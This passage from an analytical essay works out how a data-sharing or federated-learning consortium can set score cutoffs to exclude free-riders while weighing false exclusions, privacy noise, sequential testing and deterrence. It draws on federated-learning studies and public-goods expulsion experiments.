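| 36.8 | False retention costs three times as much | 5.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
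| 28.5 | The errors cost the same | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 20.3 | False exclusion costs three times as much | 0.4 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

Putting the cutoff at the midpoint here removes 14 honest members to catch 8 free-riders. That is about 16 errors in all, while a consortium that never excluded anyone would make only 10. The midpoint would be the best cutoff if half the members were free-riders and both kinds of error were weighted equally. With the same equal weighting, the best cutoff here makes 7 errors, but it lets more than half the free-riders stay.

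For any two normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, the best cutoff is

s* = M − (σ²/d) × ln[((1 − b)/b) × (E/R)],

where M is the midpoint between the means, d is the distance between them and b is the base rate. A lower base rate, a costlier false exclusion and a noisier score all reduce the best cutoff, as long as the expression in square brackets is above 1.

The base rate is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because the consortium must know how many members are free-riding before it looks at their scores. It could audit a few members chosen at random. If it guesses, it may well guess too high, since consortia often want a cutoff because they suspect free-riding. A consortium that believed 30 of its members were free-riders, when only 10 were, would set the cutoff at about 38.6. It would remove 7 honest members and 7 free-riders and make 9.8 errors, barely fewer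 than if it had removed no one. If only 1 member in 100 were a free-rider, the best cutoff would be about 10.5, and the free-rider would have only a 10 per cent chance of scoring below it. All these calculations treat the base rate and the scores as fixed, although members may change their behaviour once they know the cutoff.

### What the errors cost

In the earlier four-member example, a contributor excluded by mistake loses 10 and the other three members lose 5 each, for a total of 25. Keeping a free-rider does the contributors no direct harm, so R is zero and the rule would never exclude anyone. A consortium that pools information therefore has to put a value on the indirect harm of tolerating free-riders. That harm is easy to exaggerate because usage logs don't show it.

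Abed and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals that train a model together. Excluding an honest hospital means losing its data, while an attacker that stays in still has every update tested before it can affect the model. They compared their scheme, PoCQ, with two earlier ones, VBFL and LBFL, in simulations with 20 members, 4 of which sent deliberately corrupted updates. The members had differing sets of colon tissue images. Across five kinds of attack, there were 20 chances to exclude an attacker and 80 to exclude an honest member.

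| Scheme | Attackers kept | Honest members excluded | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 16 |
| VBFL | 8 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 33 |
| LBFL | 8 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 50 |
| Excluding nobody | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |

If keeping an attacker is as harmful as excluding an honest member, VBFL and LBFL do worse than excluding nobody. VBFL is better than PoCQ only if keeping an attacker is more than 5.25 times as harmful. LBFL is never the best choice, since it catches as many attackers as VBFL but excludes more honest members.

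The same simulations show that wrongly rejecting honest work can make a shared model less accurate. In a test with no attackers, LBFL rejected about 81 per cent of honest updates. Its model reached 71.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.6 per cent for plain averaging with no defence.

A consortium should take some care in applying these results to free-riders. An attacker that corrupts the model probably does more harm than a member that contributes nothing, so R should be lower for free-riders, which strengthens the case against the two stricter schemes. On the other hand, PoCQ's exclusions in these runs were temporary suspensions, and a suspension harms an honest member less than expulsion does. PoCQ's designers also ran the comparison themselves, on a single dataset, although they gave VBFL and LBFL the most lenient settings at which those schemes would still train.

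Many designers don't weigh the two harms at all, according to Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi in *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025). They reviewed 121 papers on the subject, including 26 on schemes that reward members according to their contributions. They argue that such schemes often treat penalties for low contributors as fair by definition and leave little room to ask whether a member lacked resources or had unusual data. They add that the harm may reach people outside the consortium. If a hospital gets a worse model because it contributed little, its patients are harmed too.

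The criticism doesn't apply equally to everyone who designs exclusion rules. Taik and colleagues acknowledge that researchers working on defending models against attackers often recognise the risk of false positives and include ways to correct them. They want designers of those defences to ask whether excluding a legitimate member would do more harm than missing an attacker. This is the comparison between E and R, but they give no figures for either. They still provide a useful start on E by listing what a wrongly excluded member loses: reputation, rewards and chances to take part in later projects. Other members may also lose trust and leave.

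### What happens when members' data differ

In the worked example, honest members' scores were assumed to vary as much as free-riders'. When members' data differ, honest scores may vary much more, because an unusual dataset can produce an unusual score. Free-riders that all do nothing may get very similar scores.

This can mean that a lower score no longer makes free-riding more likely. For example, the means could stay at 60 and 30 while the standard deviation is 25 for honest members and 10 for free-riders. With a base rate of 10 per cent, a member that scores 30 then has a 36 per cent chance of being a free-rider, but one that scores 0 has only a 5 per cent chance. Very low scores come mostly from honest members, because their scores vary more. The probability peaks at about 40 per cent, at a score of 24, so if excluding an honest member is as bad as keeping a free-rider, no score justifies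 exclusion.

*MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) uses simulations to show how much it can matter when clients' data differ. The simulations split a dataset among 100 clients and make 10 of them "liars". A liar either adds more privacy noise to its updates than the rules allow or takes far longer to train than its claimed computing power should require. The coordinator checks whether each client's speed matches its claims and whether its contribution falls within the group's normal range. It multiplies the results to get a reliability score and drops clients that score below the cutoff.

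When the clients had similar data, the cutoff hardly mattered. On three datasets, every cutoff from 0.10 to 0.35 removed all 10 liars and no honest clients, so the two groups' scores must have been far apart. The scores overlapped when the clients' data differed. These are the results for Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The fractions are presumably averages over repeated runs.

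| Cutoff | Honest clients dropped | Liars left | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 | 56.3% |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 49.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 | 46.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 0 | 63.1% |
| 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 | 58.9% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.15 removes another 1.1 liars and 1.6 honest clients, which is worthwhile if keeping a liar does at least 1.5 times as much harm as removing an honest client. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 removes the last 0.3 liars and another 3.5 honest clients, so keeping a liar would have to do almost 12 times as much harm. Raising it above 0.20 removes no more liars, and at 0.30 half of the clients removed are honest.

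Accuracy is a poor guide to the right cutoff here. It falls from 56 to 47 per cent as the cutoff rises to 0.20, then jumps to 63 per cent when the coordinator drops even more of the honest clients. Some of this variation is probably chance. In the tests on Adult where clients had similar data, every cutoff removed the same 10 liars and kept everyone else, yet accuracy ranged from 67.7 to 74.9 per cent. A consortium that tried several cutoffs and kept the one with the most accurate model might be choosing the luckiest training run.

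A cutoff that works on one dataset may also fail on another. When clients held unlike data, a cutoff of 0.10 dropped no honest clients on Adult but 3.8 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Madabushi and colleagues also tested a cutoff of 0.07 on MNIST with 10 to 500 clients. It never dropped an honest client and left at most 2.8 liars. But they could check the cutoff against a known list of liars, which a consortium doesn't have.

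Clients that exaggerate their computing power aren't quite free-riders, because they may still train on all their data and contribute usefully. A free-rider could pass the speed check by truthfully reporting a slow machine, while keeping its best data to itself. The simulations show how differences between clients' data can make a reliability score misleading, but the same cutoffs could pass or fail a very different number of free-riders.

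### Cutoffs that depend on other members' scores

*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) describes an early scheme that sets the cutoff as a fraction of an equal share of the total score. The coordinator tests each member's update on a separate set of examples and converts its accuracy into a score, using a function that exaggerates the differences between members. It then averages this score with the member's previous one and rescales everyone's scores to add up to 1, so an equal share in a group of 10 is 0.10.

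Lyu and colleagues chose the cutoffs by grid search, trying a series of values and keeping one that worked well. They settled on one-third of an equal share when members had different amounts of data, and one-sixth when members had different numbers of classes, such as one member with a single digit and another with all ten. For a group of 10, these cutoffs are 0.033 and 0.017. The lower cutoff for unequal classes fits the earlier argument, because even an honest member that has seen only one digit will do badly on a test of all ten.

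After removing a member, the coordinator rescales the remaining scores, which can cause a member who had passed to fail. Suppose the cutoff is a third of an equal share, or 0.0333 in a group of 10, and two members score 0.030 and 0.035. Removing the first raises the second's score to 0.0361, but it also raises the cutoff to 0.0370, so the second member now fails even though its behavior hasn't changed. Removing any below-average member raises the cutoff by a larger percentage than it raises the remaining scores. A consortium that uses such a rule should at least hold the cutoff constant during each round of removals.

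Lyu and colleagues recognised that a cutoff can be too low or too high, but they didn't distinguish free-riders from legitimate low contributors. Taik and colleagues include the scheme among those they criticise. Lyu and colleagues' test of free-riding was also easy, with a single free-rider that uploaded random numbers. The scheme always removed it early without reducing accuracy.

A later method, WEF-Defense, looks for signs that a member has trained the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, noticed that training changes some of a model's internal numbers much more often than others. Each member records how often each number in one layer changes by more than the average amount, and sends this record to the coordinator with its update. A free-rider that hasn't trained the model finds it hard to fake this pattern. The coordinator measures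 how far each member's record deviates from the rest, so here a high value is suspicious. It flags every member whose deviation is within 0.05 of the largest.

In simulations with 10 members and five datasets, the chosen cutoff separated every free-rider from every honest member, but a narrower range of cutoffs would have worked when members' data differed from one another. Chen and colleagues suspect that some honest members had such extreme or poor data that their records looked unusual, and that these members may have contributed little more than the free-riders did.

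A more basic problem is that the rule always flags at least one member as a free-rider, even if everyone is honest, because some member always has the largest deviation. This matters for a consortium that doesn't know whether it has any free-riders. The problem doesn't show up in the main tests because each included at least one free-rider among the 10 members.

### Privacy noise

Members of a consortium may use differential privacy, which adds random noise to their updates so that nobody can work back to the private records behind them. The noise may also make the members harder to score. If it adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 to every score in the worked example, the combined standard deviation rises from 15 to about 21. A consortium that leaves its cutoff at 28.5 then removes 6 honest members instead of 2, and makes more errors than if it excluded nobody.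 If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best cutoff falls to about 12, which removes 1 honest member and only 2 of the 10 free-riders.

Privacy noise may especially disadvantage members with rare data. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) suggests that noise can make updates based on rare examples overlap with hostile ones. The researchers trained a model to recognise nine kinds of network attack, using 10 simulated clients. The coordinator took the median of the clients' updates, which limits the influence of any unusual one. Without privacy noise, the model's detection rate for the attack it recognised worst was 75 per cent of its rate for the attack it recognised best. With the strongest privacy setting, this ratio fell to about 21 per cent, even after the researchers adjusted the training to suit the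 noise.

That is evidence that strong privacy noise and a filter for unusual updates can work badly together for rare cases, but much weaker evidence that honest members with rare data would look hostile. Tory and colleagues excluded no clients, and they present the overlap as a hypothesis to help interpret their results. Detection of the rarest attacks stayed poor even without hostile clients, and the study had only five examples of the very rarest, Worms. All 10 clients also had similar data, so none specialised in rare attacks. Tory and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when clients' data differ, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

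Two other simulations support parts of the explanation. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a quarter of the 20 simulated banking and healthcare clients were hostile, and filtering their updates helped less as the privacy noise increased. *Giskard* (2026) compares noise that each party adds to its own update with noise added after an encrypted calculation has combined the updates. When each party adds its own noise, honest updates are spread further apart before they are filtered. Adding the noise later avoids this and kept the model more accurate under attack. To get this benefit, a consortium would probably have to calculate its members' scores inside the encrypted calculation too.

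### Waiting for more evidence

So far, the consortium has decided after seeing one score. In practice it gets a new score every month or every training round, and applying the same cutoff each time is a mistake. In the original example, an honest member has only a 1.8 per cent chance of scoring below 28.5 in one month. If its scores vary independently from month to month, its chance of scoring below 28.5 at least once in a year is almost 20 per cent, so the consortium would expect to lose about 18 of its 90 honest members.

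The consortium could instead average each member's scores over several months. Averaging four independent monthly scores halves the standard deviation, from 15 to 7.5. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best cutoff rises to about 41, which removes about 9 of the 10 free-riders and fewer than 1 honest member. That is far better than any cutoff for a single month, but every decision takes four months, even for members whose first two scores leave little doubt.

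The statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to avoid the unnecessary waiting in the 1940s, for inspecting wartime supplies. His sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive observations and stops as soon as the product is high or low enough. Suppose the consortium will accept a 1 per cent chance of excluding an honest member and a 5 per cent chance of clearing a free-rider. Wald's approximate limits are then

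- exclude when the product reaches (1 − 0.05)/0.01 = 95;
- clear when it falls to 0.05/(1 − 0.01), or about 1/20;
- otherwise, wait for another score.

In the worked example, this means keeping a running total for each member. Each month, the consortium adds the points by which the member's score fell short of 45, or subtracts the points by which it exceeded 45. It excludes the member if the total reaches about 34 and clears it if the total falls to about −22. A member that scores 30 every month reaches totals of 15, 30 and 45 and is excluded in the third month. A member that scores 60 every month reaches totals of −15 and −30 and is cleared in the second.

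On average, the test takes between two and three months for either kind of member, while a test with a fixed number of scores needs four months for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The limits don't account for the base rate, so the consortium has to consider it when choosing the error rates. A product of 95 raises the odds that the member is a free-rider from 1/9 to above 10, or a probability of about 91 per cent. That is enough to justify exclusion even if a false exclusion does 10 times as much harm as a false retention.

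Waiting lets a free-rider keep its access for longer. The direct harm is greatest in a crowded compute pool, although in a safety exchange an untrustworthy member would also see another month's reports.

A member may also stop contributing after the consortium has cleared it, so the consortium has to restart the test at intervals. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, simulated 100 participants, 15 of them malicious. For the first five rounds, the malicious ones pretended to make large contributions and the system caught none of them. They then contributed nothing, but their reputations didn't separate from those of honest participants until round eight, when the system had identified 12 of the 15. The drop in contributions was easy to detect, because honest participants contributed about 7 units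 a round. Wang and Zhao used a set of warning signs, including persistently low contributions, rather than Wald's test, but any method that waits for a pattern will have some delay.

Extra months help most when a low score comes from bad luck. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the coordinator lowers the reputation of everyone who took part in a round that made the model worse. Honest members lose reputation when they share a round with an attacker and regain it in later, successful rounds. In simulations in *FLARE* (2025), the reputations of noisy but honest members also dip and then recover. A consortium that excluded members at the first dip would lose some honest members whose reputations would have recovered.

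The test also needs fresh evidence each time, so the consortium should use each month's contribution by itself rather than the running score from earlier in the report. That score keeps 80 per cent of last month's value, so a single bad month would count again in every later score.

A lasting cause of low scores is much harder to deal with. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) bases reputation largely on how often a filter accepts a member's updates. Over many rounds, reputation comes to reflect how often the filter rejects attackers and how often it wrongly rejects honest members. More rounds make the estimate more precise, but they don't make the filter better at telling attackers from honest members.

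The hospital with 50 rare scans could suffer from this. If its unusual data give it a score of about 35 every month, its total in Wald's test will rise by 10 a month and pass the limit in the fourth month. The consortium would then be 91 per cent sure that an honest hospital was a free-rider, because the calculation assumed that every honest member scores 60 on average. Rather than wait for a fifth score, the consortium would do better to measure something else, such as how much the hospital's data improve the model on rare cases.

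## How members respond to a cutoff

The calculations so far left out how the cutoff might change members' behaviour. A cutoff that looks too strict for catching free-riders may be about right for deterring free-riding, and a lenient one may deter nobody.

### What members give when nothing is required

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, predict a bleak outcome for a consortium with no rule. In their model, each member pays a fixed cost per record, and its payoff is the accuracy of the model it receives minus its total cost. Each extra record improves accuracy by less than the one before, so a member working alone stops collecting when the next record would cost more than it adds.

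One of their formulas sets accuracy at a ceiling minus 2√(k/m), where m is the number of records and k is the difficulty of the task. Suppose k is 1 and perfect accuracy is worth 1. On its own, a member whose records cost 0.001 each would collect 100, and a member whose records cost 0.008 each would collect 25. If they pool their records and both get the resulting model, the second member already benefits from the first member's 100 records. One more record would add about 0.001 to accuracy but cost the second member 0.008, so it collects none. The pool holds only the 100 records that the first member would have collected anyway.

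Karimireddy and colleagues prove the same result for any number of members. Only the member with the lowest cost collects data, and it collects no more than it would alone. If a task is too expensive for every member individually, pooling doesn't help.

The result is this extreme partly because the model treats all records as interchangeable. A hospital whose patients have a rare disease can't rely on other hospitals' ordinary scans, so it has a reason to contribute its own. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that members with different kinds of data may behave differently.

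### What a minimum contribution changes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning*, study what happens when a consortium requires a minimum contribution. Member k decides how many examples, Bₖ, to process in each training round. Its payoff is

Uₖ = θₖ ln(1 + √B) − AₖBₖ

where B is the total from all members, θₖ is how much the member values the model, and Aₖ is its cost per example in energy and time.

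With no minimum, each member has a preferred total,

βₖ = (√(1/4 + θₖ/(2Aₖ)) − 1/2)².

A member tops the pool up to that total if it can, and gives nothing if the others have already reached the total. In one simulated group of 20, 16 members contributed nothing as a result.

Now suppose the coordinator withholds the model from anyone who gives less than a minimum, M. A member that leaves gets a payoff of zero. A member that would rather give less than M will still give M if the model is worth the cost, which requires

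B₋ₖ ≥ (e^(AₖM/θₖ) − 1)² − M

where B₋ₖ is what the other members give. In any stable outcome, the members fall into four types, listed here from the highest preferred total to the lowest:

- members that give everything they have;
- at most one member that tops up the pool to its own preferred total;
- members that give exactly the minimum;
- members that leave, because the model isn't worth the minimum to them.

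A cutoff may leave no stable outcome, as Huang and colleagues show in an example with two members. Each member can process up to 100 examples at a cost of 1 per example, and the minimum contribution is 20. Member 1 values the model highly (θ = 103.41) and wants a total of 45 examples processed. Member 2 values it much less (θ = 9.39) and wants only about 3. Under the joining condition, member 2 contributes 20 only if member 1 contributes at least 34.97.

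If member 2 stays out, member 1 gives 45, which is enough for member 2 to join and give 20. Member 1 then needs to give only 25 to reach its preferred total, so it cuts back. But 25 is too little for member 2, so it leaves, member 1 goes back to 45, and the cycle repeats.

A minimum of 5 avoids this. Member 2 always finds it worthwhile to give 5, and member 1 gives the other 40. The total is still 45, which member 1 would have given alone, so the rule shifts some of the contribution to member 2 without adding to the pool. No minimum up to 45 would raise the total in this example. With a minimum of up to about 19, both members contribute, and member 1 cuts back by whatever member 2 adds. From about 21, member 2 stays out and member 1 gives 45. Between about 19 and 21, no outcome is stable.

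A minimum raises the total only when the required contributions add up to more than the keenest member wants. With nine members like member 2, a minimum of 5 would bring in 45 from them, and member 1 would still have to give 5 to keep its access, for a total of 50. With twenty such members, the total would be 105.

This is probably why the rule does so much better in Huang and colleagues' simulations, which had 20, 50 or 100 members. Without a minimum, only about one to six members contributed on average. With the minimum set to maximise total payoff, over 90 per cent of members contributed in 10 of the 15 settings, and about 75 per cent in the worst one. The amount of data processed per round rose as much as ninefold.

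These results look better than a real consortium should expect. The model never sets the minimum above the smallest member's capacity, so every member can comply. It therefore doesn't cover the small university or any other member too small to meet the requirement. This cap on the minimum may also have affected the results. Capacities ranged from 30 to 150, and when a quarter of the members were of the keener, lower-cost type, the chosen minimum was between 30 and 35. A higher minimum might have produced a higher total payoff by shutting out the smallest members.

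When there is no stable outcome, the simulations also remove the members that keep switching, one at a time, until a stable outcome exists. In the two-member example, they would remove member 2, which was willing to give 20 whenever member 1 gave enough.

Members also report their own costs and capacities, and Huang and colleagues leave the problem of false reports to later work. Since the smallest reported capacity limits the minimum, one member could lower everyone's minimum by understating its capacity.

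Having everyone contribute may not be best for a consortium, either. Huang and colleagues also calculated the plan with the highest total payoff, ignoring fairness and whether members would agree to it. That plan had the fewest contributors of any scheme they compared, because a few well-equipped members did the work for everyone. The minimum contribution achieved about 92 per cent of that payoff. A consortium might still prefer the minimum contribution, since the few members doing all the work under the other plan would probably object.

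Karimireddy and colleagues propose a sliding scale instead of a cutoff. A member that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that point, each extra record gets it accuracy worth slightly more than the record costs to collect, until it receives the full model. In equilibrium, every member contributes enough to get the full model. Under the accuracy formula above, if there are three or more members with equal costs, each contributes between one and a half and three times what it would have collected alone.

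The scale has two drawbacks. It uses the whole gain from cooperation to get more data, so members end up no better off than if they had worked alone. It also assumes that a member can always collect more data at the same cost. A hospital with only 50 scans of a disease can't collect more, and might get back little more than its own model. The basic version requires the coordinator to know each member's costs, though Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a version for unknown costs.

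### How high a cutoff must be to deter free-riding

In Huang and colleagues' model, a member that gives the minimum is certain to keep its access. With a noisy score, contributing only makes exclusion less likely. Let f be the chance that the consortium excludes a free-rider and h the chance that it excludes an honest member. Let L be the value a member loses if excluded, and c the net cost of contributing, after subtracting what the member gets back from its own contribution. Free-riding saves c but raises the expected loss from hL to fL, so contributing pays only if

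(f − h)L ≥ c.

In the earlier four-member game, a member gains 5 by withholding, and each later round of membership is worth 10 to a contributor. If exclusion lasts one round, c is half of L, so f must exceed h by at least 50 percentage points.

For the two bell curves in the previous section, the cutoff has to rise to about 31 to meet this requirement. At 28.5, the best cutoff when the two errors were equally bad, the difference is only 44 points.

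| Cutoff | Chance of excluding a free-rider | Chance of excluding an honest member | Highest cost of contributing at which free-riding doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 9.7% | 0.05% | 10% of L |
| 28.5 | 46.0% | 1.8% | 44% of L |
| 31 | 52.7% | 2.7% | 50% of L |
| 45 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68% of L |
| 59 | 97.3% | 47.3% | 50% of L |
| 70 | 99.6% | 74.8% | 25% of L |

Raising the cutoff above 45 makes it a weaker deterrent. At a cutoff of 70, an honest member will probably lose its access anyway, so it has little reason to spend on contributing. If contributing costs more than 68 per cent of L, no cutoff on this score gives members enough reason to contribute.

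The share of members who free-ride had a large effect on the best cutoff for catching them, but it doesn't appear in the deterrence condition. When only 1 member in 100 was a free-rider, the best cutoff for catching them fell to 10.5, which deters free-riding only if contributing costs less than a tenth of L. A consortium that keeps lowering its cutoff as free-riding becomes rarer may therefore make free-riding more common again.

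Excluding members for longer increases L, so a lower cutoff can deter them. In the four-member game, a cutoff of about 20 deters members when exclusion lasts two rounds, and a cutoff of about 11 is enough when it lasts five. Honest members do better under the longer exclusion because mistakes become so rare. Their expected loss per decision falls from about 0.27 units with a one-round exclusion to 0.03 with a five-round one.

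That advantage disappears in the earlier example where members' data differ and honest members' scores have a standard deviation of 25, compared with 10 for free-riders. A one-round exclusion then needs a cutoff of about 34, which excludes 15 per cent of honest members each time. A five-round exclusion needs a cutoff of about 20, which still excludes 5 per cent of them. The longer exclusion raises honest members' expected loss from about 1.5 to 2.7 units.

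Honest members also have to find the consortium worth joining. If V is the value of membership before the cost of contributing, an honest member joins only if

V ≥ c + hL.

If exclusion leaves a member no worse off than an outsider, L is at most V, and any cutoff that makes contributing better than free-riding also makes joining worthwhile. The joining condition must be checked separately when exclusion does further damage, for example to a company's reputation. Suppose contributing costs half of V and L is three times V. With a cutoff of 45, the cost of contributing and the risk of exclusion together take up 98 per cent of V. A cutoff of about 16 would be enough, because the threat of exclusion is so severe.

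The deterrence condition may fail for a legitimate low contributor even when it holds for everyone else. The hospital with rare scans scored about 35 on average when it contributed honestly. If it would score 30 by contributing nothing, then at a cutoff of 31, contributing honestly lowers its chance of exclusion only from 53 to 39 per cent, and no other cutoff does noticeably better. Unless contributing costs the hospital less than about 13 per cent of L, it would free-ride if it were purely self-interested.

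### Excluding members everyone believes to be honest

Suppose the cutoff of 31 gets all 100 members to contribute. Their scores still vary, so about 2.7 members fall below the cutoff each month, all of them honest. The other members can work this out and may wonder why they should exclude anyone.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse the same problem in a cartel. The firms agree to limit production and keep prices high, but no firm can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree that if the price falls below a set trigger, they will all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period before limiting production again.

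In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price means weak demand. They still start a price war when the price falls below the trigger, because if they let low prices pass, each firm would gain by overproducing and the agreement would no longer hold. In a numerical example based on estimates for American railways in the 1880s, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, which leads to about one ten-week price war a year even though no firm cheats.

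A consortium that forgave every low score would have the same problem, since members would soon learn that free-riding was safe. In the four-member game, a cutoff of 31 with one-round exclusions lowers a contributor's average from 20 a round to about 19.3, counting both its own unlucky exclusions and the contributions lost when others are excluded. That is still far more than the 10 it would get if everyone withheld. A member that didn't know in advance whose scores would be unlucky would therefore have good reason to accept the rule.

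This defence of the rule is reasonable, but it assumes all members are equally likely to be unlucky. The hospital has a 39 per cent chance of exclusion each time, against 2.7 per cent for a typical honest member, so it would have much less reason to agree.

Green and Porter assume that a cartel can't single out one firm for punishment, so every firm suffers through the price war. A consortium, by contrast, excludes a single member and may damage its reputation. If the cutoff is working, the consortium should expect that member to be honest, so it shouldn't describe the exclusion as a finding of free-riding.

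The remaining members may also be reluctant to exclude someone. In a price war, no firm gains by limiting its own production while the others compete. But in the four-member game, each of the others loses 5 units when an honest member is excluded, so they would all gain by making an exception. Fixing the rule in advance and having a non-member apply it would probably help.

### Laboratory groups that could expel members

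The defence also assumes that members would stop contributing without the threat. Laboratory experiments give some support for this, although the participants were students playing for small sums.

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman put 128 students into groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 experimental dollars and chose how many to pool. Each pooled dollar paid 0.20 to every member, or 3.20 in total. In groups that could not expel members, players pooled 67 per cent of their money in the first round, 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the last.

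In the games with expulsion, players saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to remove people. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player spent the remaining rounds in a second group, with only 5 dollars a round. Among students who had already played without expulsion, contributions began at 83 per cent and reached nearly 98 per cent by the twelfth round. Other students played two games with expulsion, and in the second, every player still in the original group contributed everything in rounds 10 through 13.

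The groups did this with few expulsions. They removed an average of 4.5 of the 16 players when the expulsion game followed an ordinary one. Groups that played two expulsion games removed an average of 2.25 in the first and 1.25 in the second. Average earnings, including those of the expelled players, were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

Contributions fell sharply in the final round, when no vote could follow and the threat of expulsion stopped working. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that fear of expulsion had been the main reason contributions were high, and suggest that relying on it kept players from learning to trust one another. A consortium could see a similar drop near the end of a project, or from a member that already plans to leave, because L in the deterrence condition is then close to zero.

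The losses from expulsion are easier to see in small groups. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) ran a similar experiment with 96 students in 16 groups of six. Each pooled token paid 0.6 to every member. Expelled players kept their 10 tokens a round but lost all access to the pool. Over ten rounds, the groups expelled 33 players, about a third of the total.

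After the first few rounds, the remaining players contributed over 80 per cent of their tokens. If expelled players are counted as contributing nothing, the figure was about 70 per cent, still well above the level without expulsion. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues report that average earnings also rose, but the evidence that the gains outweighed the loss of members was weaker than the evidence that the remaining players contributed more.

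In both experiments, all players received the same amount each round and could see exactly what the others gave, so a low contribution was always a choice. Most of the players expelled in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' groups had contributed something in their last round before removal, and those contributors gave just over 6 of their 10 dollars on average. They counted as free-riders only because their groups expected members to give nearly everything. If some players had received only 6 dollars, a group that judged members by the amount contributed might have expelled them even if they gave all of it.

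Players also voted to expel others even though a successful vote cost each supporter $0.25 and expelling a partial contributor meant losing that player's later contributions. Cinyabuguma and colleagues had designed the game so that players who cared only about their own earnings, and knew the others did too, would never vote to expel anyone. They infer that some people dislike free-riding enough to pay to stop it. It is unclear whether companies would do the same.

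Self-interest can be enough to make members exclude free-riders when the pooled resource is rival. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) models how strategies spread through a population when contributors can pay to exclude free-riders and divide the pool among whoever is left. Suppose a group of five has one contributor, which puts in 1 unit that the pool turns into 3. If it excludes the other four, it keeps all 3 units and makes a profit of 2, less the cost of excluding them. It still profits if exclusion costs less than 0.5 units per free-rider. A lone contributor that fined free-riders would bear the cost of fining them without gaining a larger share of the pool.

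This fits a crowded compute cluster better than an exchange of safety reports. The result also depends on whether identifying free-riders costs little. Sasaki and Uchida note that if excluders must pay for monitoring, contributors who leave monitoring to others will do better and replace them. A consortium can avoid this by sharing the cost of scoring among all members.

### What happens when the record is wrong

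Other experiments have tested punishment with unreliable records, though they used fines instead of exclusion. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) had students play 50 rounds in groups of three. Each player received 20 tokens a round and contributed all or none of them. In half the conditions, the public record showed 10 per cent of contributions as no contribution, but it never showed a contribution when a player had made none.

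After seeing the record, players in some groups could pay to fine one another. Each token spent on an ordinary fine took 3 tokens from the other player, up to a limit. A strong fine took 6 tokens for each one spent, with no limit.

| Fines available | Average contribution, accurate record | Average earnings, accurate record | Average contribution, faulty record | Average earnings, faulty record |
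|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Fines increased contributions whether or not the record was accurate. But when it was faulty, players with ordinary fines earned less than players with none, because they kept paying to fine others and being fined themselves throughout the game. A simple comparison of group averages couldn't rule out chance as the cause of that difference (p = 0.32). Players with strong fines earned about as much as players with none.

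Ambrus and Greiner found that players who were fined after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Honest members whom a consortium suspends by mistake and then readmits could react the same way. The share of "no contribution" entries that are false also grows as cooperation improves. With strong fines and a faulty record, players contributed about 80 per cent of the time and roughly 29 per cent of these entries were false, but if everyone had contributed, all of them would have been false.

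Players in one experiment didn't become much more cautious about fining one another when they knew their information was poor. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), groups of four played ten rounds with information about one another's contributions that was accurate 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time. As the information became less reliable, players fined one another more often, though more lightly. They fined many contributors, and the fines on free-riders were too mild to change their behaviour much. Groups with fines were about as well off as groups without them at 90 per cent accuracy, and worse off at 50 per cent.

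These results should apply only partly to exclusion. A fined player can contribute again in the next round, but an excluded member's contributions are lost while it is out. Every fine also uses up money, whereas the threat of exclusion uses up little when nobody scores below the cutoff. In both experiments, individual players decided whom to fine, so some of the harm may have come from poor or spiteful decisions.

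A later experiment in Ambrus and Greiner (2015), *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, supports that last point. It compared individual punishment with punishment by majority vote. Voting led to more cooperation and higher average earnings, even when the record was unreliable, mainly because it reduced the punishment of contributors. Voting can stop one hostile member from punishing a rival, although it can't correct a faulty record that all the voters share.

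## Fixed, ranked and adjustable cutoffs in working communities

The students in those experiments removed one another by vote. A community with tens of thousands of members can't easily do that, so it usually sets a numerical cutoff for everyone. The best-documented examples are file-sharing communities that ban members who upload too little. eBay also once made its seller badge harder to earn, although losing a badge is milder than exclusion.

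### Three kinds of cutoff

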